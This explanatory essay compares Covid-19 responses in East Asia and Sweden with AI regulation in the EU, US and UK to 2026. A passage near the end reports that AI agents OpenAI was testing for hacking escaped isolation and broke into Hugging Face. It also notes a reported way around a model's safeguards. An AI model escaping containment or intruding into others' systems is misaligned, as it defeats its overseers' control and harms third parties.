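South Korea did the opposite of Sweden and became much stricter after a recent failure. It had already tried to learn from earlier outbreaks, revising its Quarantine Act and setting up the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention after SARS, another coronavirus disease, hit East Asia in 2003, according to *Preparing for the Pandemic (2015-2020)*. The Devpolicy Blog adds that a 2010 law incorporated lessons from the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

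None of this was enough in May 2015, when a traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), also caused by a coronavirus, into South Korea. The country had the largest outbreak outside the Middle East, with 186 cases and 38 deaths. The Regulatory Review's *South Korea's Success Against COVID-19* explains that the main infectious disease law did not list MERS, so the government lacked a legal basis for a broader response. Officials also refused at first to name the hospitals where people had caught the disease.

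Our World in Data's *Emerging COVID-19 success story* counts 48 reforms after this failure. Regulators gained the power to approve new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency, and contact tracers could use phone and bank card records. The government also had to publish where patients had been. Many of these changes respond directly to specific failures in 2015, which fits process sequencing.

The reforms proved useful within five years. By 5 March 2020, South Korea had carried out 145,000 Covid-19 tests, more than the United States, France, Italy, Japan and Britain combined, according to the Munk School's *Lonely streets in Seoul*. Devpolicy Blog's *South Korea's COVID-19 response* (2020) credits an outbreak plan that officials had practised in advance, and says the country avoided a drastic lockdown. Public alerts about patients' movements sometimes exposed their private lives, but the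 blog says Koreans generally accepted this loss of privacy.

A long tradition can't explain why the same country failed in 2015 and succeeded in 2020. Other things changed in those five years too, including the president, and Covid-19 differs from MERS. But the new powers were in force before Covid-19 appeared, and officials used them within weeks.

Taiwan had its disaster earlier, during SARS in 2003, when officials sealed off a Taipei hospital with about a thousand people inside and dozens of people in Taiwan died in the epidemic. The government tightened its law on communicable diseases and in 2004 created a national command centre for health emergencies. On 31 December 2019 it began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan, and it activated its epidemic command centre on 20 January 2020, the day before Taiwan found its first case.

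Capano and colleagues note that Taiwanese politicians discussed the virus as a matter of national security and treated any risk of mass contagion as unacceptable. Taiwan's tense relationship with China probably contributed to that view. That relationship also gave the government a lasting reason to distrust early reassurance from Beijing, even without the memory of SARS.

| Response | Body | Instrument |
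|---|---|---|
| **Sweden, HIV, 1985** | Existing: medical officers and courts | Familiar reporting, tracing and isolation |
| **Denmark, HIV, 1987** | Existing: National Board of Health, with gay organisations | Familiar education, without the familiar compulsion |
| **Sweden, Covid-19, 2020** | Existing: Public Health Agency | Familiar advice, with some new restrictions |
| **South Korea, Covid-19, 2020** | Existing: disease control agency from 2004 | Familiar tracing and quarantine, with testing and data powers from after 2015 |
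| **Taiwan, Covid-19, 2020** | Existing: command centre from 2004 | Familiar border checks and quarantine, revised after SARS |

In every row, an existing body acted first. But the South Korean and Taiwanese bodies were only sixteen years old, and their governments had created them for this kind of emergency, so they hardly represent a long national tradition.

### Preparation and experience

Capano and colleagues propose a general model in which a government's response to Covid-19 depended on how well prepared the country was and whether it had recently faced a similar disease.

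| | Recent experience | Little or outdated experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Well prepared** | Fairly early, steady and strong response, as in many Asian countries | Late, slow and weaker response, as in some North American and European countries |
| **Poorly prepared** | Early, fast and strong response, as in many African countries | Late and slow response, then strong measures in a panic, as in Italy |

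In this model, when a country acts depends more on its recent experience than on its hospitals, budgets or plans. Countries with that experience act early even if they are poorly prepared, and those without it act late.

The evidence for the model is suggestive. It accompanied ten case studies published in July 2020, so the scholars sorted the countries after seeing how they had responded. Some cases also fit only if "experience" is defined broadly. Turkey had no recent epidemic comparable to SARS, so its strong response is attributed to its experience of a refugee crisis and its centralised presidency. Israel's is attributed to a history of overreacting to threats. China had extensive experience with SARS, but its early response was still confused.

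Accounts differ on whether Canada learned from SARS, which killed 44 people there in 2003. The country founded a national public health agency the next year, much as South Korea and Taiwan created theirs. Capano and colleagues think Canada applied the lessons of SARS, though imperfectly, and failed to protect people in care homes. Kilian thinks it learned nothing, and reports that officials had shut down the country's early warning network for epidemics only months before Covid-19 appeared and that the auditor general found the agency unprepared.

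Canada and Taiwan had the same disaster in the same year and both founded new bodies, so remembering a disaster clearly isn't enough to keep a country prepared. Preparedness seems to last when a government keeps practising for the next disaster and has a continuing reason to worry. Historian Martin Halliwell, whose work Colbrook also reviews, describes how American governments have repeatedly raised public health spending during epidemics and cut it afterwards.

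On balance, recent memory explains these cases better than long tradition does. South Korea's success followed directly from changes it had made after 2015, and Sweden's coercion against HIV came more directly from its drug policy than from its quarantines of the 1830s. The older traditions were consistent with opposite responses in Sweden and failed to predict the response in most of West Germany. Recent memory also has a weakness as an explanation, because researchers find it easily in countries that did well and tend not to look for it in those that did badly.

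### A standard response

In the same research, Capano and colleagues found that most governments adopted some version of a common package of measures, which counts against any explanation based on national differences. They used software to sort more than 8,000 policy announcements from 190 countries, made between 31 December 2019 and 23 April 2020, into 13 themes, including travel restrictions, school closures, health screening and curfews. Over 1,800 of the announcements came in the week when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic.

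If each country had relied mainly on its own regulatory methods, the measures should have differed more. Governments differed mostly in when they acted and how strictly. Their measures were probably similar both because they copied each other and because there are only so many ways to keep people apart without a vaccine. Announcements are a rough measure, however, because a strict law and a polite request can fall under the same theme, which was the difference between Denmark's response and Sweden's.

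Studies of American states compare governments that share a constitution and much of their history. *Institutional Capacities, Partisan Divisions, and Federal Tensions* finds that a state's administrative capacity explains how well it collected and published data about Covid-19 in 2020, but that party politics explains its early measures against the virus. Conflicts between and within the parties continued to affect state policy more than geography or the severity of the outbreak did.

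Capacity seems to matter more for whether a policy works. *State Capacity and COVID-19 Responses* (December 2024) finds that measures against the virus significantly reduced death rates only in states with higher capacity. *COVID-19 and the state* (2021) compares whole countries and finds that more effective states had better health outcomes, but only after allowing for other factors, so the result depends on choosing the right ones. CDDRL's *Informal Capacity and California Local Government Responses to COVID-19* also points out that researchers tend to measure capacity by formal resources such as staff and money.

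Administrative capacity takes decades to build, so governments partly inherit it. But it is distinct from an inherited preference for quarantine or advice, because a capable government can carry out either one. In Baldwin's view, for example, Sweden competently pursued the wrong policy.

According to Witt, American states and cities have led the response to epidemics since the early years of the republic, and that tradition survived in 2020. It allowed governors from different parties to choose different policies for the same disease.

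## The European Union's AI Act, 2021–2026

Governments had days or weeks to decide how to respond to Covid-19, but the EU took more than three years to write its AI Act, which left a much fuller record of what the legislators considered and why.

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021). But the proposal looked more like the EU's rules for products such as toys and lifts. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of its wording to a 2008 EU decision on the marketing of products.

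### The product-safety template

That decision belongs to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general system for product safety. The system began in 1985 as the New Approach, after years of member states trying to agree on detailed technical rules product by product. In 2008 the EU strengthened its checks on certifiers and on products already on sale. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts 29 mostly product-specific directives in the framework.

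A toy trampoline goes through it like this:

1. EU law sets essential requirements in general terms, for example that a toy must not endanger the children who use it.
2. A European standards organisation writes a harmonised standard for trampolines, with exact measurements and tests. Manufacturers don't have to use it, but those that do enjoy a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the product meets the legal requirements.
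3. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the trampoline against the requirements or the standard. For some riskier products it must also hire a notified body, an independent certifier such as one of the German TÜVs.
4. The manufacturer attaches the CE mark and can then sell the trampoline anywhere in the EU.
5. National market surveillance authorities check products on sale and can order dangerous ones off the market.

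No official has to approve the trampoline first. The 2008 decision's reason is that the manufacturer knows the design in detail and is "best placed to carry out the complete conformity assessment procedure".

The EU could have modelled the AI Act on other EU laws, and the result could have been quite different. Public authorities must approve medicines and GM crops before anyone can sell them, and data protection law gives individuals rights that specialised regulators enforce.

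The EU's legal powers explain part of the choice. Its treaties let it harmonise rules for the single market but give it no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The Commission based the Act mainly on the power to harmonise. Article 1, as reproduced in Springlex's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), accordingly names the internal market first, then health, safety and fundamental rights.

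The final text clearly links AI to product law, and the analogy it draws between an old technology and a new one is unusually explicit. *Recital 9*, an introductory paragraph of the Act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for rules consistent with the New Legislative Framework. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Act also extends the EU's market surveillance regulation to AI by treating every reference to a "product" as including AI systems.

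Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked for the same link by mapping which terms occur together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The most central terms in the EU texts included "conformity assessment" and "notified body", while those in the American texts included areas such as education and employment. They conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify. This is weak additional evidence, since the EU texts include the Act itself. Central terms can also be unimportant in practice, and notified bodies matter little for most high-risk AI.

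### How a hiring program gets its CE mark

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, and places few or no duties on most others. Between these are high-risk systems, which are either safety components of regulated products or systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists in an annex. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk because recruitment is on the list.

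The company must manage the program's risks for as long as the program is in use and train it on data that represent the applicants well enough. The program must keep logs, and a person must be able to oversee it and overrule its rankings. The company can follow harmonised standards for these requirements where they exist. It then checks its own documentation and quality management, signs a declaration, registers the program in an EU database and adds a CE mark.

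Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act's annex, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require assessment by a notified body, an outside certifier. According to a recital, legislators limited outside certification at first because certifiers' experience was in product safety and the risks of AI were different. This is an odd argument in a product-safety law, because it implies that part of the existing product-safety system wasn't ready to handle AI.

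Employers who buy the program have duties too. Under the 2021 draft, an employer's only duty on human oversight was to follow the instructions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that a company willing to take risks could write lenient instructions. The final Act requires employers to assign oversight to competent people with enough authority, and to tell applicants that the program is in use.

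Once the program is on sale, the company must monitor it and report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights. The national authority can demand the company's documents, order changes or take the program off the market.

### Can a standard protect rights?

The program might shortlist 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women. An engineer can test a trampoline by loading the frame until it bends, but no similar test shows whether this gap is unlawful. Under EU equality law, that depends partly on whether the criterion behind the gap is justified for the job, so the same program could be lawful at one employer and unlawful at another. A standard can specify how to measure the gap, but it can hardly settle in advance how large a gap is acceptable.

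Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mostly objected to who would make such choices. They expected the real rules to come from two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which the draft did not mention. Consumer groups struggle to take part in these organisations' technical work, and many people affected by AI have no representation there. The European Parliament can't veto a standard. They also warned that courts might find that the arrangement unlawfully delegated public power.

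*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds the Act's repeated references to fundamental rights unusual for this kind of law. It also questions how standards can form part of EU law when nobody debates them democratically and the EU doesn't publish them in full. The objection about publication weakened in March 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public had a right to see four harmonised standards, including one for children's chemistry sets.

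Supporters can reply that the Act was not meant to replace the law on rights. Recital 9 leaves data protection, equality and employment law in force, so a rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination. The logs and documents the Act requires might give her evidence she would otherwise lack. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that ordinary safety standards also involve value judgements, such as how much risk is tolerable, which would make the difference between trampolines and hiring programs one of degree.

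This defence is reasonable, but it depends on somebody reading the documents, and an applicant has no general right to see the technical file. The legislators seem to have accepted part of the criticism. Unlike the 2021 draft, the final Act gives people the right to complain to an authority and, in some cases, to ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. Adding these tools from rights law is an example of layering.

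### Models with no single purpose

The Prague company can follow these steps because it knows what its program is for. The intended purpose determines whether a system is high-risk, which data are representative and which errors matter. A general-purpose model can rank applicants, write poems and answer chemistry questions, and its developer can't foresee every use.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) targeted the risks of specific uses. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius already saw that this approach was a poor fit for GPT-3, an early text-generating model from OpenAI. The draft required chatbot providers to make sure that people knew they were dealing with a machine. But anyone could use GPT-3 to write tweets, so it was unclear who the provider of the resulting bot was, or whether the model should add "#bot"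 to everything it wrote.

The first serious attempt at a solution came from the Council, which represents the member governments. It had been discussing general-purpose systems since 2021, and on 6 December 2022 it proposed applying some of the existing high-risk requirements to them, once the Commission had worked out how. ChatGPT made these rules much more urgent, but it can't have been the original reason for them, because OpenAI had released it only six days before the proposal. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models", however people later used the models.

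France, Germany and Italy resisted this in November 2023. They argued that the risks came from uses of AI, not the technology itself, and they wanted developers to follow codes of conduct. This argument was closer to America's position on GM crops than to Europe's. France and Germany also had young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with American developers.

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act, describes disagreements ranging from its scope to its enforcement. According to europeansources.info, the negotiators reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023, and the EU published the Act on 12 July 2024.

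The deal kept binding duties on developers but made most of those duties light. All developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document their models. A smaller group, whose models pose "systemic risk", must test for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Whether a developer belongs to this group depends mainly on the amount of computation used to train its model.

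| Part of the model rules | Where it came from | Why legislators included it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Product law | Regulators need to know how a model works |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Product law, where manufacturers depend on their suppliers | These companies can't meet their own duties without it |
| Harmonised standards | Product law | Developers get a settled way to show compliance |
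| Code of practice | EU policy on online platforms | Developers need guidance until standards exist |
| Systemic-risk duties | Mostly new, though the law on online platforms uses the same term | Harm from one model could spread to many products |
| Enforcement by the Commission | Competition law and the law on large online platforms | Expertise is scarce, so the EU concentrated it in one place |

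The negotiators also left out some of the old system, so a model needs no CE mark or certification before release. The less familiar parts of the law mostly came from other areas of EU regulation. The clearest novelty is that the law attaches safety duties to a model before anyone has decided what it is for.

### The AI Office

The Parliament wanted an independent AI Office with its own legal personality. The Commission instead set up the office inside its digital department in early 2024, and the Act left enforcement of its rules on AI models to the Commission. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* calls the office a "quasi-agency" because it has no legal independence but seems to have some discretion in practice.

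The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August 2026. Such a request can start an inquiry but isn't a finding that anyone has broken the rules, so it gives little indication of how willing the Commission will be to use its stronger powers.

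### The Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The AI part of the package became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

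| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay may last longer for some programs. If the Prague company starts selling its program before December 2027, it can generally keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design.

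The Omnibus loosened parts of the Act but also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. It covers systems built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

### Did the old template cause the delay?

According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the postponement was mainly because the standards and the national authorities were late. In 2021 the Commission expected the first standards in 2024 or 2025. It formally asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. As of early 2026, they were unlikely to be complete before the end of the year, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

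Reusing the product-safety template probably caused some of the delay, because a law that depends on technical standards is held up when those standards are late. Standards for trampolines are based on long experience of how trampolines break. The groups writing AI standards had to agree on good practice while researchers were still working it out. They also had to agree on questions about rights that engineers don't usually settle.

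The model rules offer a rough comparison. Nearly 1,000 participants helped to produce the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, about nine months after drafting began. It was two months late but came out before the duties took effect in August. Developers got this guidance sooner partly because the code covers far fewer companies and products and gives them less legal certainty, since signing it doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

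A completely new system could also have been late. Somebody would still have had to decide what "sufficiently representative" data means, and a new agency would have needed staff before it could start. It isn't clear that the template delayed the national authorities, since any law that relied on member states could have had the same problem. The Commission could also have written its own "common specifications" to replace the missing standards, as the Act allowed in this situation.

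Politics also contributed to the delay. The Commission presented the wider package as a way to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Omnibus also weakened a duty to make sure that staff understand AI, which late standards can't easily explain, and moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into the machinery rules. Late standards were a good reason for delay, but the Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on companies.

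*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* argues that some legal uncertainty is useful, because regulators and companies learn what a vague requirement should mean by trying to apply it. This may be true of companies that test their systems under a regulator's supervision, but it is less reassuring for a job applicant assessed by AI. The second part of the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* says the delays may be a sensible response to bottlenecks, but warns that they could leave people less protected as AI spreads.

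### Existing bodies and familiar instruments

| Response | Body | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk rules** | Mostly existing: standards organisations and national authorities | Familiar: essential requirements, standards, self-assessment and the CE mark, with some new rights |
| **Model rules** | Existing: the Commission, with a new AI Office | Mixed: familiar documentation, codes and fines, with new duties on models that have no set purpose |

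The high-risk rules are among the best-documented cases of a government reusing existing law, since the legislators copied the wording and acknowledged the source. The rules support the weak form of the claim about tradition, because they show that the EU chose a familiar instrument. They don't show that Europe is traditionally precautionary, since the EU lets most developers of high-risk AI assess their own compliance, even though it requires official approval for a GM soybean.

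The AI Act set common rules but left some room for national traditions. Spain set up a new agency to supervise AI, while Germany's government chose its existing telecommunications and energy regulator.

The rules for general-purpose AI models are weaker evidence of tradition's influence. Legislators first tried to extend the old template to these models, then wrote a separate chapter when it didn't fit. They still made the Commission responsible for enforcement, although the Parliament had proposed an independent body.

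The Omnibus has since brought the two sets of rules closer together. It gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over many AI systems that run on their developer's own model. The AI Office will supervise a program for ranking job applicants if OpenAI builds it on one of its own models, but the Czech authorities will supervise the same program if the Prague company builds it on that model.

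## The United States and the United Kingdom on AI, 2022–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later the EU had its AI Act, but neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had passed a comprehensive law on AI. Both governments relied mainly on existing laws and agencies. American policy changed course several times in those years, which helps show how much of the response depended on those laws and agencies and how much on the people using them.

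### Powers from the Cold War

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Executive orders direct federal agencies, but they can't impose duties on companies unless a statute allows it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law passed during the Korean War. The act is best known for letting the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but it also lets officials demand information from industry. Biden's order used it to make developers report safety tests on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Commerce Department had proposed but not finalized a detailed reporting rule when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

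Earlier presidents had used the act to keep gas flowing to California's utilities and to get food and water to Puerto Rico after a hurricane, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Those uses addressed shortages. Using the act to ask a company how dangerous its product might be was a new purpose, which makes it a case of conversion.

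In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the same act for nearly the opposite purpose. Anthropic would not let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it had no interest in such uses but wanted no restrictions beyond those in the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline, after which he might invoke the act. Joel Dodge, a lawyer who studies industrial policy, told AP that the act had never forced a company to make a product it considered unsafe. Copp and Duncan reported in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* that another specialist doubted anyone had ever used the act this way.

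The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a term it more often applies to firms with suspected ties to hostile governments. Anthropic sued and lost, as Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff, from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

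Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that other firms' models could do the same things (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and it also said the government's letter gave no detailed explanation, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

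### General laws and the courts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), founded in 1914, can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, so its statute doesn't need to mention AI to cover it. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In 2024 it settled a case against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake product reviews. A year later, under Trump's appointees, the FTC cancelled that settlement, although the statute hadn't changed.

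*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation doesn't mean the agency has found a violation.

Some lawyers would rely on inherited law even more. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that judges can extend existing rules on defamation, negligence and defective products to AI case by case. They distrust new statutes because companies reorganise around them and then defend them, even when the rules are bad. This reasoning follows the theory of path dependence, and it implies that legislatures should wait until they know what a new statute would lead to.

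The argument works well for harms with an identifiable victim and a company that can pay, but less well for large accidents, as the liability rule in the steamboat law of 1838 showed. Dickinson and Frazier do allow for temporary statutes where a risk is new and affects a whole system. The frontier AI risks that worry people most arguably fit that description.

### Promises to the White House

In July and September 2023, fifteen companies promised the Biden White House that they would take precautions such as testing their models before release. Trump's administration at first focused on removing rules, so *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the president's order of 2 June 2026 as a sharp change. Officials had become worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

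The US executive order on AI and cybersecurity invites developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other partners receive it. Earlier drafts set the limit at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The National Security Agency, an existing intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* reports that the order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

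*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, before the first draft appeared. The final text states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval. Americans have needed official approval for new drugs for generations, so licensing was a familiar instrument too, but the White House rejected it. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different, older power to issue an export directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models.

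TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* notes that firms with government contracts may have to take part in the "voluntary" reviews. It is hard to tell from outside whether they will. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that officials had finished the framework by 3 August but gave no details of its contents.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Each company promised four layers of control:

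1. internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as hacking or helping to make weapons
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

Listed American companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. The accord may borrow this approach from financial auditing, but the similarity doesn't show why anyone chose it. Financial audits are dependable because federal law requires them and a public board inspects the auditors, and the accord has neither safeguard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies also have no common auditor or testing method.

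Of recent American AI policies, the accord best fits a tradition of voluntary pledges. Presidents of both parties have used such pledges, and five of the six signatories had already made some in 2023. But a pledge is also what any president can get most easily when Congress hasn't passed a law. The accord's text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes, says only that it "may make sense" to turn the pledges into law later.

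In the United States, even voluntary cooperation can lead to lawsuits. The signatories of the AI Responsibility Accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust problems. Plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

### Auditing the developers

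Several states made binding rules while the White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety disclosures from frontier developers. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits. California then passed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a process for validating AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would also have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if they held a private safety certificate.

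Private inspection under state supervision is an old arrangement, used by Prussia's boiler associations. AI auditors have a harder job than boiler inspectors did, because boilers had a standard pressure test, while researchers still disagree about how to test whether a model would misbehave.

An auditor hired by a developer has the same reason to be lenient as the steamboat inspectors of 1838, who were paid by the boats' owners. Validation can reduce this problem if the state is willing to disqualify lenient auditors.

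### The states and Washington

Federal pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies mostly want it for AI, because they prefer one set of rules to fifty. Opponents fear that Congress would abolish the state rules and put little in their place.

| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **July 2025** | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
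| **December 2025** | Executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband money | In force |
| **March 2026** | White House framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| **July 2026** | FTC statement that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it | Still a proposal |
| **July 2026** | FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives | Under revision |

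Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department had filed over it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new version relies on notices to consumers and drops many of the testing requirements. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025, so they had doubts before anyone sued.

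The FTC's proposal is another conversion, since it would use a consumer protection statute against state consumer protections. The privacy group EPIC says the agency has no authority to do this.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the main industry lobby in this dispute, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), nearly all of this is extra tax revenue, based on the association's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.

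Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had circulated an earlier plan in June that would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act covers developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and would stop states from adding duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed to let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones, an approach known as floor pre-emption that Congress has often used in environmental law.

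At a debate in December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia suggested that Washington handle catastrophic risks and leave matters such as child safety to the states. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he said of the proposed freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The failure of state steamboat inspection supports the federal part of his proposal, because frontier models cross state lines even more easily than boats do.

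### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to an August report by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, called *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

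By the beginning of December, the government had responded to the attack mostly by using existing powers in new ways rather than creating new ones. Some measures that looked like responses had begun before the attack.

| Response | Body | Instrument | Begun before the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FTC investigation** | Existing | Familiar general powers | Apparently |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Existing: Congress | New federal duties, if it passes | Yes, as a draft in June |
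| **California auditor laws** | Existing: state legislature | New validation of auditors | Yes, as bills in 2025 |
| **Senate inquiry, September** | Existing | Familiar oversight | No |
| **White House accord, September** | Existing: White House | Familiar pledge, with new layers of audit | No |
| **Super Intelligence Force, October** | New task force of existing officials | Familiar: a report | No |

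The FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026). By contrast, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened the Senate inquiry to examine the breach.

The accord's wording reflects the attack, since the companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also links the accord to recent hacking incidents and notes that it creates no new legal requirements.

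Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. It is a committee, although he had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the FTC and the government's personnel office. They had 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

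The force's charter calls for ways to improve the federal response to AI incidents "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. This is unusually direct evidence of how governments fall back on the powers they already have. Clayton also said the report would recommend what role the federal government should play, so it could still propose something new.

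The elections of 3 November may prove more important than any of these. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that more than half of voters told an exit poll that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Some future committee chairs were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Path dependence predicts this sort of organised interest, which the existing committees created.

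Congress acted faster after the steamboat explosions of 1838 and 1852, passing laws within three months, but those explosions killed dozens of people at a time and the Hugging Face attack killed nobody.

### Existing regulators in Britain

The British government published a policy paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023. It proposed that existing regulators apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields, with no new regulator and, at first, no new law. Ministers argued that these regulators knew their industries and that a rigid statute could hold back innovation.

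Al-Maamari (2025) explains in *Between Innovation and Oversight* that under this approach, the Financial Conduct Authority issues guidance on AI in finance and the medicines regulator oversees medical devices that use AI. The data protection and equality regulators each cover part of what a program that ranks job applicants does, but no regulator is responsible for recruitment as a whole.

General-purpose models are even harder to regulate because they belong to no single sector. Al-Maamari reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, feared that advanced systems would fall into gaps between regulators. The EU had the same problem when it tried to regulate AI by intended purpose. It added a chapter on general-purpose models to its law, while Britain set up the AI Safety Institute.

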